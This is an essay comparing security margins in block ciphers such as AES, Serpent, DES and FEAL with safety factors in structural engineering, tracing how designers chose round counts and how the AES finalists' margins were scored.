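# Security margins in cipher design and safety factors in engineering

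## What a margin is and which unknowns it is meant to cover

A safety margin is the distance between the conditions designers expect and the conditions under which their design fails. Structural engineers make beams, bridges and aircraft parts stronger than the heaviest expected load requires. Cryptographers design ciphers, which scramble data so that only someone with the right secret can read it, and they repeat the scrambling more times than the best known attack can undo. Both have to choose the size of the margin without knowing which loads or attacks will come.

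People have probably always built with safety margins by feel, but putting a number on the margin is newer. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the term "safety factor" to an 1858 mechanics manual and notes that in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

Margins have drawbacks, so designers can't make them as large as they like. Extra steel costs money and adds weight, and a cipher with twice as many rounds takes about twice as long to run. Hansson's encyclopedia entry, *Safety Factors*, describes the same trade-off in trees. Thick trunks help trees survive storms, but taller, thinner neighbours may take their light.

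### Ciphers, keys and rounds

A cipher uses a key, a secret string of bits, to turn readable data (the plaintext) into unreadable data (the ciphertext). Anyone who holds the key can reverse the process. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001, works on 128-bit blocks, and its smallest version uses a 128-bit key.

AES and the designs that competed with it are iterated ciphers. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001), NIST's account of the competition, explains that such a cipher applies one transformation to the block repeatedly, each time with new material derived from the key. Each pass is called a round. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini of the AI company Anthropic, describes the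 four steps of an AES round: a fixed lookup table replaces each of the 16 bytes in the block, a second step moves the bytes around, a third mixes them in groups of four, and the last combines the result with key material. No single step is hard to undo, and the cipher's strength comes from repeating the round.

An attacker can always try every key. For a 128-bit key this takes 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, a 39-digit number that serves as the benchmark for other attacks. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES under the name Rijndael, use the term *shortcut attack* in their proposal, *The Rijndael Block Cipher*, for any attack more efficient than this exhaustive search. A shortcut need not be practical. One attack on a seven-round version of AES, published in 2013, takes work equal to about 2⁹⁹ encryptions, and the attacker must first obtain the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ blocks that he chooses.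 Nobody can do this, but the attack still counts as a shortcut because both numbers are far below 2¹²⁷.

Cryptanalysts, the people who try to break ciphers, may attack only seven rounds of a ten-round cipher because each additional round tends to blur the patterns they look for. For example, they might encrypt pairs of plaintexts that differ in a chosen way and check whether the ciphertexts differ in some predictable way more often than chance would allow. A version with rounds removed is therefore easier to attack, and an attack on one is called a reduced-round attack. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version of DES, the older American standard, in two minutes on a personal computer. Their attack on the full sixteen-round cipher required 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts, and at the time of the AES competition NIST knew of no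 case of anyone carrying it out.

Strictly speaking, a cipher with fewer rounds is a different cipher. Nechvatal and colleagues point out that a design could be secure with *n* rounds even if an attack breaks it with *n* − 1. They still thought it prudent to consider reduced-round attacks, because cryptanalysts habitually build on them and attacks improve with time.

### Load, strength and breaking

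The load on a structure is the force it has to bear, such as its own weight, traffic, wind or the pressure in a fuel tank. Its strength is the largest load it can carry before it fails. NASA's *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012) gives the terms that the US Army Air Corps fixed in the 1930s to end confusion over what to call these loads. The *limit load* is the largest load that engineers expect the structure to meet in service. The *ultimate load* is the limit load multiplied by the required safety factor, and the structure must carry it without breaking.

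"Fails" can mean several different things. A steel beam can bend permanently, snap, buckle sideways, or crack after a million small loads, which engineers call fatigue. Each of these is a *failure mode*, a way in which a thing can fail. Hansson notes that a safety factor typically protects against one particular failure mode, so a part may need one factor for permanent bending and another for fatigue.

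### Difference and ratio

A cipher's *security margin* is the number of rounds its designers specify minus the largest number that anyone has attacked. If they specify ten rounds and attacks have reached seven, the margin is three rounds.

A *safety factor* is the ratio of strength to expected load. A beam that can carry 150 units and is expected to carry 100 has a safety factor of 1.5, the customary figure for aircraft.

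Both measures can be applied to either object. The beam has a margin of 50 units, and the cipher has a safety factor of 10/7, or about 1.43. But the two measures can give different answers about which of two designs is safer. A cipher with twenty rounds, fifteen of them attacked, has a larger margin than this one (five rounds instead of three) but a smaller safety factor (1.33 instead of 1.43). Rounds also aren't equivalent across ciphers, since some designs need two rounds to alter as much of the block as AES alters in one.

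The term "margin of safety" can also mislead. Aerospace engineers use it for the ratio of a part's strength to its ultimate load, minus one, and the ultimate load already includes the safety factor. If a part has an ultimate load of 150 units and can carry 165, its margin of safety is 165/150 − 1, or 0.10. A margin of zero is acceptable because the part still has exactly the strength the rules require.

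A margin requires a scale, a known or estimated point of failure on that scale, and a setting that the designer can place beyond that point. For a steel beam, the scale is load. Engineers estimate the breaking point from theory and from tests that break samples of the material, and they set the margin by choosing the thickness of the steel. For a cipher, the scale is the number of rounds, and the designer simply chooses a higher number.

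A cipher's breaking point is harder to determine than a beam's. A laboratory can load a beam until it gives way, but no equivalent test exists for a cipher. The seven in "seven of ten" is only the number of rounds broken by the best published attack. A better attack may already be possible, so the margin is at most three rounds. Nechvatal and colleagues call the assessment of any unbroken cipher "largely guesswork".

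Counting rounds is also a coarse way to measure the margin. Nasr and Carlini report an improvement, found by a large language model, that cuts the running time of the seven-round attack by a factor of roughly 200 to 800. The attack is still far from practical, and they could check it only in parts and on a scaled-down cipher. If the improvement holds up, attackers have made real progress, yet the margin is still three rounds. Certain attacks on all ten rounds also beat exhaustive search, by about two bits, or a factor of about four. Read literally, "shortcut attack" would include these, and the margin of AES would be zero. The figure of seven excludes them, which seems sensible given how little they save, but this means the breaking point depends partly on which attacks one counts.

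### Four kinds of unknown

Designers add a margin because they do not know everything about what they are designing for, and there are at least four kinds of unknowns it may need to cover.

*Ordinary variation* is familiar scatter, such as the small differences in strength between steel bars from the same mill, or the difference in weight between one year's heaviest truck and the next year's. Engineers can often describe it with probability distributions, although Hansson warns that there is little data at the extremes. Two curves that fit the test results about equally well may give very different estimates for the rare, very weak bars, which are the ones that matter. Ciphers have little variation of this kind, since every correct copy of AES computes the same function. The nearest equivalent is a weak key. For one rival design in the AES competition, cryptanalysts estimated that about one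 key in 2⁸⁰ would leave detectable patterns through more rounds than the other keys did.

Another unknown is *a larger load, or a better attack, of a known kind*. Trucks get heavier than any on record, or a cryptanalyst extends a method from six rounds to seven. The designer had the right scale and mechanism but underestimated how heavy the load would get or how many rounds the attack would reach. A margin is an obvious answer, and people disagree only about how large it should be.

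A margin may not protect against *a failure mode that nobody considered*. If engineers check a beam against one heavy load but not for fatigue, it may crack under years of light traffic without the load ever coming near the limit. Similarly, a cipher may resist every attack on its inputs and outputs and still leak its key through the time or electric power a chip uses to run it. In both cases, the designer failed to track the relevant quantity, rather than underestimating it.

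The last unknown is *gross error*, a mistake in design, construction or use that falls outside the variation the rules allow for. Examples include a misplaced decimal point in the load calculation, a missing row of bolts, and a program that picks predictable keys.

The four categories are not sharply divided. If an engineer knows about buckling but uses a poor formula for it, the problem could count as a known kind of failure or as an error. Still, the categories differ in what extra strength or extra rounds could do about them.

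Engineers disagree about how many of the four unknowns a safety factor is meant to cover. According to Hansson, safety factors in standard accounts of structural mechanics compensate for five sources of failure: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of the failure mechanism, possibly unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. These include all four unknowns. He argues that probability calculations cannot replace safety factors because of the last three sources, since a calculation can hardly correct for the chance that it is itself wrong.

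Raju and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They say the factor covers things such as variation in workmanship and material and the limits of the analysis, but is not designed to cover uncertainty about external loads, major variation in material properties, or a poor understanding of failure modes.

Part of this conflict is about scope. The NASA paper is about aerospace structures, where the standard factor assumes well-characterised materials and well-understood load paths, while Hansson describes engineering in general. But some of the conflict remains. If each factor guards against one mechanism, as Hansson himself says, it is hard to see how any factor could be chosen to guard against a mechanism that nobody knows about. It can help only by luck, when the unknown mechanism happens to use up the same strength that the engineer has provided in excess.

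A safety factor can also, by luck, give useful protection against problems nobody anticipated. Suppose a beam can carry 150 units and the expected load is 100. If an unsuspected flaw removes a fifth of its strength, it can still carry 120 and stands. If corrosion that nobody allowed for instead removes two units a year, the beam takes 25 years to weaken to the expected load, so the factor helps only if someone inspects the beam in that time. And if the builders left out one of its supports, the beam may fall whether the engineer chose a factor of 1.5 or 3. So a list of what safety factors are intended to cover, like the one Hansson reports, does not settle what they actually cover, which depends on how the particular failure works.

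Structural reliability theory, which calculates the probability that load exceeds strength, has mostly dealt with ordinary variation. In *On the Dependency Between Optimal Redundancy and Optimal Inspection of Structural Systems* (2025), Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues distinguish this variation from abnormal loads, unanticipated failure modes and gross errors, which they note the theory typically leaves to quality control. They consider this a serious gap, because they think well-built and well-maintained structures do not typically fail from a high ordinary load meeting an unusually weak part. Bruce Ellingwood made a related complaint in *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (1987). He wrote that most structural failures come from errors in planning, design, construction and use, but that design codes did not account for errors in design and construction.

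Cryptographers have a milder version of the same worry. Nechvatal and colleagues used the number of rounds attacked as a first approximation when they compared the AES candidates, but they cautioned that it may not predict well how a cipher will resist new attack techniques. They also noted that the count is biased against designs that attract more scrutiny, a problem that doesn't arise with the beam. When more people study a cipher, they tend to attack more rounds, so a large margin may only mean that few people have tried to break it.

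Which of the four unknowns a margin covers therefore depends on each field's record as much as on its definitions, and may differ between ciphers and structures. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence, where *misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Extra rounds are supposed to protect a cipher against attacks that nobody has yet found. Could developers give an AI system a similar margin against kinds of misalignment that nobody has yet seen? If so, what scale would measure that margin, at what point on the scale would the system fail, and what could developers increase to move the system further from that point?

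## How designers choose the number of rounds in a cipher

Designers work out how many rounds the best attack they know of can break, then add more as a security margin. In *AES Proposal*, Daemen and Rijmen (1999), the designers of Rijndael, report that they knew of no shortcut attack on more than six rounds of the version with a 128-bit key and 128-bit blocks. They added four rounds as a security margin, for a total of ten. This explanation first appeared in the second version of the proposal.

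### The attack on six rounds

The figure of six comes from the Square attack, named after an older cipher similar to Rijndael that Daemen and Rijmen designed with Lars Knudsen. Daemen and Rijmen's argument for adding four rounds depends on how this attack works.

The attacker obtains the encryptions of 256 plaintexts that agree in 15 of their 16 bytes and take each of the 256 possible values once in the remaining byte. The mixing step spreads this variation to four bytes in the first round and to all sixteen in the second. At that point each byte still takes every value exactly once across the 256 encryptions. XOR compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The mixing in the third round destroys the pattern but leaves a weaker one, in which the XOR of the 256 values at any byte position is zero.

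In a four-round version of the cipher, only one round remains after that. The attacker guesses one byte of the last round's key, uses the guess to undo the last round for one byte of each ciphertext, and checks whether the results XOR to zero. A wrong guess passes this test about one time in 256, so a second set of 256 plaintexts usually rules out any wrong guesses that remain. The whole attack takes very little computation, about 2⁹ encryptions.

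Extending the attack by a fifth round at the end means guessing four more bytes of key and raises the work to 2⁴⁰ encryptions. Adding a sixth round at the beginning means guessing another four bytes, which brings the requirements to 2³² chosen plaintexts and work equal to 2⁷² encryptions. The six-round attack was faster than trying every key, though not practical in 1999. Daemen and Rijmen found no way to extend it to a seventh round and keep it faster than trying every key.

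### Why they added four rounds

Daemen and Rijmen gave Rijndael four more rounds than the six that attackers can break, partly because of diffusion, the speed at which a small change spreads through the block. After two rounds of Rijndael, every bit of the block depends on every bit from two rounds earlier, and flipping a single bit is likely to change about half of the block. Four extra rounds therefore provide full diffusion once before the six rounds and once after them. They would have added less security to a cipher like DES, in which each round changes only half of the block. Daemen and Rijmen note that ciphers of this type need at least three rounds for full diffusion, and typically four or more.

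The designers' other reason was that adding rounds lengthens the pattern an attacker has to trace. Most attacks follow a pattern through *n* rounds and then gain one or two more rounds by guessing parts of the key. By the designers' count, the Square attack uses a four-round pattern to break six rounds. If attackers can still gain only two rounds by guessing, they need an eight-round pattern to break ten rounds, so adding two thirds more rounds doubles the length of the pattern they need.

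This argument depends on its "if" being true. Someone who found a cleverer way to guess key bytes at the ends could break a seventh or eighth round without a longer pattern, and the doubling would not help against that. The diffusion argument also concerns the methods attackers were using in 1999. Both arguments make it plausible that four rounds are a large margin, but neither explains why the number should be four rather than three or five.

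Rijndael has 12 rounds with a 192-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, because its designers added a round for every 32 bits of key beyond 128. A longer key needs more rounds because an attack counts as a shortcut if it is faster than exhaustive search, which takes longer with a longer key. Exhaustive search for a 256-bit key takes 2²⁵⁵ attempts on average, so an attack that takes 2²⁰⁰ is a shortcut against the 256-bit version but useless against the 128-bit version. Judging by the Square attack, one round per 32 bits is a sensible rate. Extending the attack from five rounds to six multiplied the work by 2³², and 32 more key bits multiply the work of exhaustive search by the same factor.

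Daemen and Rijmen also worried that a longer key would help attackers who know part of the key or can obtain encryptions under several keys related in a known way. They had found no threatening attack of this kind even on six rounds, so they considered the rule conservative. They also mentioned that the number of rounds could be changed as a parameter "in case of security problems".

### How differential cryptanalysis works

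For most attacks, Daemen and Rijmen's evidence for the number of rounds was that capable people had looked for better attacks and failed to find any, but for differential cryptanalysis they also had a proof.

Suppose an attacker encrypts two plaintexts. He doesn't know the key, so he can't work out what either of them looks like after the first round. However, he may be able to predict the *difference* between them, meaning their XOR. Don Coppersmith, who helped design DES at IBM, explains why in a paper on how the cipher stood up to this method. As Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, shows, the key cancels out when the cipher XORs the same key material *k* into two values *a* and *b*:

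(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

Steps that only move bits around or XOR them together also change the difference predictably. The main obstacle for an attacker is the cipher's lookup tables, called S-boxes. An attacker who knows the difference between two inputs to an S-box can't be sure of the difference between the outputs, but some output differences are more likely than others. Coppersmith gives an example from DES in which a certain input difference can lead to only eight of the sixteen possible output differences, and one of those eight occurs for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. An attacker who guesses that output difference will be right a quarter of the time.

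The attacker combines many such predictions into a trail, a list of the differences expected from one round to the next. The probability that a pair of plaintexts follows the whole trail is roughly the product of the probabilities at each S-box. Identical inputs to an S-box always give identical outputs, so only S-boxes whose inputs differ lower the probability. Cryptographers call these S-boxes *active*.

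The attacker looks for a trail that covers all but the last few rounds, then encrypts many pairs with the right starting difference. For each pair, he works backwards from the ciphertexts with every possible value of some of the last round's key bits, and notes which values lead to the predicted difference. Pairs that followed the trail all give the correct value, while the others give random ones, so after enough pairs the correct value has come up more often than the rest. If the trail has a probability of one in a thousand, the attacker needs at least a few thousand pairs. If the probability is low enough, he needs more pairs than exist.

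### Twenty-five active S-boxes

Designers can make trails unlikely by choosing an S-box that gives each step of a trail a low probability, and by arranging the mixing so that every trail passes through many S-boxes. Rijndael's designers did both but relied more on the mixing.

An attacker who knows the nonzero difference between two inputs to Rijndael's S-box can predict the output difference with probability at most 2⁻⁶, or one in 64. The mixing step works on columns of four bytes. If a column contains any difference, its input and output together have at least five differing bytes, so one differing input byte produces four differing output bytes, and two produce at least three. Another step then moves the four bytes of each column to four different columns.

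An attacker might begin with a difference in one byte, which makes one S-box active in the first round. The mixing turns one differing byte into four, so four S-boxes are active in the second round. Those four bytes then move to separate columns, and the mixing spreads each to a full column, so all sixteen S-boxes are active in the third. If the attacker is lucky, the differences then shrink to one byte per column, which leaves four active in the fourth. The total is 1 + 4 + 16 + 4 = 25 active S-boxes.

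Daemen and Rijmen prove that no trail can do better:

1. In the first two rounds together, there are at least five active S-boxes for every column that contains a difference when it enters the second round.
2. The same holds for the third and fourth rounds, counting the columns that contain a difference when they enter the fourth.
3. Because the cipher scatters the bytes of each column, these two numbers of columns add up to at least five.
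4. Any four rounds therefore have at least 5 × 5 = 25 active S-boxes.

A four-round trail in Rijndael has at least 25 active S-boxes, each with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶, so the trail has a probability of at most (2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰. There are only 2¹²⁷ pairs of 128-bit blocks with any given difference. An attacker who had encrypted every possible block could therefore expect at most 2¹²⁷ × 2⁻¹⁵⁰ = 2⁻²³ pairs to follow the trail, which gives at most about one chance in eight million of finding one. Since differential attacks need a trail through all but two or three rounds, they should fail once Rijndael has six or seven rounds. Eight-round trails have a probability of at most 2⁻³⁰⁰.

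The same 25 S-boxes limit linear cryptanalysis, a method that Mitsuru Matsui published in the early 1990s. The attacker predicts whether certain input and output bits XOR to 0 or 1, rather than predicting differences. This requires a correlation well above 2⁻⁶⁴, and no four-round trail has a correlation above 2⁻⁷⁵.

The extra rounds also leave room for a worse S-box. The designers estimate that a randomly chosen S-box would typically allow bets with a probability between 2⁻⁵ and 2⁻⁴. The bound for four rounds would then be 2⁻¹²⁵ to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is no longer low enough, but the bound for eight rounds would be 2⁻²⁵⁰ to 2⁻²⁰⁰. They included this estimate in case anyone suspected a trapdoor in their S-box and wanted to replace it. They thought that even an average S-box would probably resist both methods at the specified number of rounds.

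### What the bound leaves out

The Square attack is one reason Rijndael needed a security margin despite the 2⁻¹⁵⁰ probability bound. The attack doesn't rely on how likely differences are to spread through the cipher, so the bound doesn't apply to it, and it works equally well whichever S-box the designers choose. It reached six rounds, about as many as differential attacks could have been expected to reach. Since a second, completely different method got this far, it is reasonable to worry that a third might too.

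Daemen and Rijmen also considered the other attacks known at the time, but had weaker evidence that Rijndael resists them. For truncated differentials, which track groups of related trails instead of single ones, they looked for attacks on six or more rounds and found none faster than exhaustive search. They argued that related-key attacks were very unlikely to succeed because of how Rijndael derives its round keys.

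The bound has a gap even for differential cryptanalysis. It applies to single trails, but an attacker only cares about the starting and final differences, and many trails can connect the same two. *The Wide Trail Design Strategy*, a later paper by Daemen and Rijmen on their method, acknowledges that many unlikely trails could add up to one likely outcome. This is unavoidable to some extent, because for any key, some starting difference must lead to some final difference with a probability of at least 2⁻¹²⁷, however many rounds the cipher has.

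Daemen and Rijmen's defence is that these coincidences depend on the key. If no single trail is likely, a probable outcome must come from many trails, each followed by about one pair, and a different key would change which pairs follow which trails. An attacker who doesn't know the key therefore can't tell which differences to try. This seems convincing as long as pairs spread over the trails more or less at random. But cryptanalysts had already seen trails cluster in some ciphers, and Daemen and Rijmen left open whether this happens in ciphers built like Rijndael. They called their approach a sound design strategy that "doesn't result in a proof of security".

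The proposal has one sentence on attacks that nobody had thought of. The designers expected exhaustive search to remain the best attack because they had left a considerable margin over every attack they knew, but they realised that "it is impossible to make non-speculative statements on things unknown". So they could calculate how much protection each round gave against differential cryptanalysis, and had to use their judgement for everything else.

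### Serpent's 32 rounds

Other designers with much the same knowledge made a more cautious choice. Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen entered the cipher Serpent in the AES competition. Biham had developed differential cryptanalysis with Adi Shamir, and Knudsen had worked on Square, so both knew well how ciphers fail. In *Serpent*, they estimated that sixteen rounds would make the cipher as secure as triple-DES, which applies DES three times, and twice as fast as DES, but they specified 32 rounds "to put the algorithm's security beyond question".

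Serpent's designers calculated that a six-round trail through the cipher has a probability of at most 2⁻⁵⁸, and a seven-round trail less than 2⁻⁷⁰. A thirteen-round trail therefore has a probability below 2⁻¹²⁸, which is too low to exploit in a cipher with 128-bit blocks. The best attack on DES used a trail three rounds shorter than the cipher, and an equally good attack on sixteen-round Serpent would need a thirteen-round trail. This is roughly why sixteen rounds looked like enough. For the full cipher, the designers assumed that an attacker could cover eight of the 32 rounds without a trail, which they thought unlikely. The attacker would still need a 24-round trail, with a probability of at most 2⁻²³².

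In *The Case for Serpent*, Anderson, Biham and Knudsen (2000) wrote that people often asked why they wouldn't allow sixteen rounds, given that Serpent was "secure today with at most 16 rounds". They answered that the cipher had to last. In their original proposal, they had planned for 25 years of use as a standard and another 25 in systems that nobody had replaced. By 2000 they wanted it to stay secure for at least a century, because some of the data would need protection for a human lifetime after the cipher went out of use. They said they had no real idea what a hundred years of mathematics would bring, but noted that better attacks usually increase the number of rounds a cipher needs.

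Anderson and colleagues also worried about Serpent's reputation. The public had concluded that DES was broken because of attacks that needed impossible amounts of data, even though the discoverers tried hard to explain that the attacks were impractical. Anderson and colleagues feared that sixteen-round Serpent might face a similar attack in fifty years. They thought this unlikely, but wrote that "'unlikely' isn't enough". On this view, a security margin should protect a cipher even against attacks that would only damage people's trust in it.

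Anderson, Biham and Knudsen gave Serpent twice as many rounds as are enough to block all known shortcut attacks, according to *A Candidate Block Cipher for the Advanced Encryption Standard* on their website. This rule isn't directly comparable with Rijndael's six plus four, because Rijndael's designers counted from the largest version that an attack could break, while Serpent's designers counted from a version they believed to be safe. Rijndael's smallest unbroken version had seven rounds, so Serpent's rule would have given it fourteen. Anderson and colleagues argued in 2000 that the other finalists had no more margin than sixteen-round Serpent and ought to add rounds.

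They also warned against treating key length and the number of rounds as substitutes. A longer key helps if computers become much faster, or if a poor random number generator makes some key bits predictable. More rounds help if mathematicians find a better attack. A version of Serpent with a 256-bit key and 16 rounds would face different threats from one with a 128-bit key and 32 rounds.

The extra rounds made Serpent slower. Its designers pointed out that it was still about as fast as DES in software and was the fastest finalist in hardware. But they conceded that Rijndael was faster overall because it had fewer rounds, and NIST chose Rijndael.

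I think neither team was clearly wrong given the evidence they had. They knew the same attacks but disagreed about how long a cipher should last and how much speed to give up for that.

### What DES and FEAL taught designers

Both teams could calculate how much security each round added because differential cryptanalysis was public by the 1990s. According to Coppersmith, the IBM team that designed DES knew about it by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After discussions with the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency, they kept it secret because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have lost the United States an advantage over other countries. They also kept their design rules secret, since the rules would have revealed the method.

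The DES design rules that Coppersmith later published resemble the reasoning behind Rijndael. One rule says that for any input difference to an S-box, no output difference may occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who predicts the output difference is right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules force trails to spread, so that on average at least 1.6 S-boxes are active in each round. A trail through twelve rounds therefore has at least about 19 active S-boxes and a probability of at most about 2⁻³⁸. The best trails anyone has found are considerably less likely than that.

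Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, first reported attacks faster than exhaustive search on up to fifteen of the sixteen rounds of DES. They later reached all sixteen, so by the usual definition its security margin fell from one round to zero. Coppersmith still considered DES safe from the attack. He thought it misleading to compare the 2⁴⁷ plaintexts it requires with the 2⁵⁶ possible keys, because an attacker can try keys on his own computers but must get the machine that holds the secret key to encrypt the plaintexts, which total more than 10¹⁵ bytes.

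Coppersmith was defending his own work twenty years later, so his account deserves some caution, but the cipher itself supports it. Other researchers had already worked out several of the rules by examining the S-boxes, and in their book on the attack Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. Coppersmith credits the secret knowledge for the S-boxes and the way the cipher distributes their outputs, not for the number of rounds. He also declined to tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team knew.

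FEAL shows what could happen to designers without that knowledge. Akihiro Shimizu and Shoji Miyaguchi of the Japanese telephone company NTT designed it to run fast on small processors, and published it in 1987, when nobody had yet described differential cryptanalysis in public. Matsui (2012), in *Celebrating the 25th year of FEAL*, calls it the first commercially successful cipher in Japan, and lists its versions and the attacks on them:

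| Version | Year | Rounds | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEAL-4 | 1987 | 4 | 1988: 100 to 10,000 chosen plaintexts. 1991: 8 chosen plaintexts |
| FEAL-8 | 1988 | 8 | 1990: 10,000 chosen plaintexts. 1991: 2,000 chosen plaintexts |
| FEAL-N | 1990 | Variable, 32 recommended | 1991: faster than exhaustive search for up to 31 rounds (Biham and Shamir) |

FEAL's designers responded to the attack on four rounds by doubling the number of rounds without changing the round itself. Biham and Shamir (1991), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of Feal and N-Hash*, explain why this added so little security. Some differences pass through three rounds of FEAL with certainty, and one trail gets through six rounds with a probability of 1/128. An attack on FEAL-8 needs about eight plaintext pairs that follow this trail, so about a thousand pairs are enough. Their program found the key on a personal computer in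 less than two minutes, with a success rate above 95 percent.

After Biham and Shamir announced this result, the designers proposed FEAL-N, in which users could choose the number of rounds. But Biham and Shamir had a trail that they could extend to any number of rounds, and each additional round lowered its probability only by a factor of four. Their attack therefore beat exhaustive search for every version with up to 31 rounds. At 31 rounds it was hardly practical, since it required 2⁶³ chosen plaintexts, half of all possible 64-bit blocks. Another version, FEAL-NX, doubled the key length, but this did not help because the attack recovers the round keys directly.

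FEAL's designers, Shimizu and Miyaguchi, doubled its rounds from four to eight. Serpent's designers also doubled theirs, but the extra rounds added much less security to FEAL, which Shimizu and Miyaguchi had no way of knowing at the time. Each round of FEAL lowered the probability of a trail by a factor of 2². Six rounds of Serpent lower the probability of any trail to 2⁻⁵⁸ or less, which is nearly a factor of 2¹⁰ per round. Rijndael's bound of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ over four rounds is equivalent to a factor of more than 2³⁷ per round.

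*Self evaluation of FEAL-NX*, a later assessment, concludes that FEAL is safe from differential and linear cryptanalysis with 32 or more rounds. Thirty-two rounds is eight times the original number, and the added rounds slow a cipher whose main attraction was its speed. It is also only one more round than Biham and Shamir could attack.

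## What the safety factors of the AES finalists predicted

FEAL-N and Serpent both had 32 rounds, but by 2000 cryptanalysts had attacks on 31 rounds of FEAL-N and only nine rounds of Serpent. The number of rounds in a cipher therefore means little unless it is compared with the number that cryptanalysts have attacked.

In May 2000, NIST was about to choose among five finalists for the AES: Rijndael, Serpent, IBM's MARS, RC6 from RSA Laboratories, and Twofish, by Bruce Schneier and others. Twofish's designers made the comparison for all five. Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (2000), in *The Twofish Team’s Final Comments on AES Selection*, defined a cipher's safety factor as

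σ = *n*/*b*

where *n* is the number of rounds in the full cipher and *b* is the largest number of rounds that anyone has broken. A broken cipher has a safety factor of 1. A factor of 2 means that attacks have reached half of the rounds.

| Finalist | Rounds (*n*) | Rounds broken (*b*) | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | 3.56 |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | 2.67 |
| MARS | 16 core, 16 mixing | weighted count | 1.90 |
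| Rijndael, 256-bit key | 14 | 9 | 1.56 |
| Rijndael, 192-bit key | 12 | 9 | 1.33 |
| RC6 | 20 | 17 | 1.18 |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 10 | 9 | 1.11 |

Schneier and colleagues wanted a factor of at least 2, which Lars Knudsen had recommended to NIST a year earlier. RC6 would have needed 34 rounds to reach it, and Rijndael would have needed 18, which would have made it 80 percent slower. Without the extra rounds, they wrote, the two ciphers would pose "unacceptable security risks", since even moderate progress in cryptanalysis could endanger them. The worst outcome they could imagine was "a successful attack a decade from now, even an 'academic attack'". They expected such an attack to cause havoc in many systems and thought it might expose data encrypted years before.

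### Where the ratio came from

The idea began as a way to compare speeds fairly. Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, presented it at a NIST conference in Rome. *Second Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Conference* (Dworkin, 1999) summarises his talk. NIST had not specified how strong a cipher had to be for a given speed. Some teams had added only a few rounds to the number they believed secure, while Serpent's had doubled it, so a plain speed test favoured the ciphers with the smallest margins. Biham estimated the "minimal secure rounds" of each candidate, the smallest number at which he believed no attack would beat exhaustive search. He then added two rounds and compared the speeds of these versions. Twofish came first, Serpent second and Rijndael fourth.

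Audience members asked Biham whether two extra rounds gave every cipher the same margin, and he acknowledged the difficulty. They also asked about the candidate CAST-256, for which he had assumed an attack on 32 rounds. He thought its designers had reported something like that, but said he could be mistaken. He did know of attacks on more than 20 rounds, which he had not yet published. So even an expert could be unsure of *b*, and the published value could be out of date.

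Adi Shamir suggested at the same conference that NIST turn the idea into a rule. A cipher would have a couple of rounds more than its minimal secure number with a 128-bit key, twice the minimum with a 256-bit key, and something in between with a 192-bit key. The best published attack on Rijndael at the time reached six rounds. If Rijndael's minimum was seven, Shamir's rule required about nine rounds for the shortest key and fourteen for the longest. Rijndael has ten and fourteen, so it would have passed this test in 1999 but failed the Twofish team's test a year later.

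Biham, Knudsen and Schneier's team had an interest in seeing ciphers judged by the safety factor, because their own did well on it. Serpent, which Biham and Knudsen had helped to design, had the highest safety factor of the five finalists, and Twofish, from Schneier's team, had the second highest. Rijndael's designers had the opposite interest. Anyone can check the division, but the result depends on which attacks are counted, and the competitors could use their own judgement about that.

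### Which attacks count

Schneier and colleagues counted every attack that is faster than exhaustive search and either finds the key or serves as a *distinguisher*, a test that tells a cipher apart from an ideal one without necessarily revealing the key. They called this definition of an attack "fairly arbitrary" but thought that excluding some attacks as unfair or unimportant would be worse.

Both of the lowest scores depend on this choice. Rijndael's *b* of nine comes from an attack on the version with a 256-bit key, and the attack also requires encryptions under 255 other keys that the attacker has related to the secret one. Schneier and colleagues used nine for all three key lengths because they had too little data on the shorter keys, and they acknowledged the bias. The best attack on the version with a 128-bit key reached seven rounds, which gives a factor of 10/7, or 1.43, instead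 of 1.11. RC6's 17 rounds come from a statistical test that works for only about one key in 2⁸⁰. NIST's highest count for ordinary keys was 15 rounds, which gives a factor of 1.33.

MARS was harder to score because it surrounds 16 core rounds with 16 simpler mixing rounds. The Twofish team gave each mixing round a weight α and chose the α most favourable to MARS. They reported α = 0.30 and a safety factor of 1.90, but these figures are hard to reproduce. The best attacks they knew of covered either 11 core rounds alone or 8 core rounds with the full mixing layers. If the full layers are all 16 mixing rounds, an α of 0.30 gives the second attack a factor of (16 + 4.8)/(8 + 4.8), or 1.63, and no α raises the lower of the two attacks' factors above 1.73. The reported safety factor doesn't change the ranking, but its second decimal place isn't reliable.

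### Why NIST accepted Rijndael's margin

NIST wanted to know how likely it was that anyone would find a shortcut attack on a finalist with all its rounds within several decades. Nechvatal and colleagues considered the safety factor but decided not to rely on it or any other single number.

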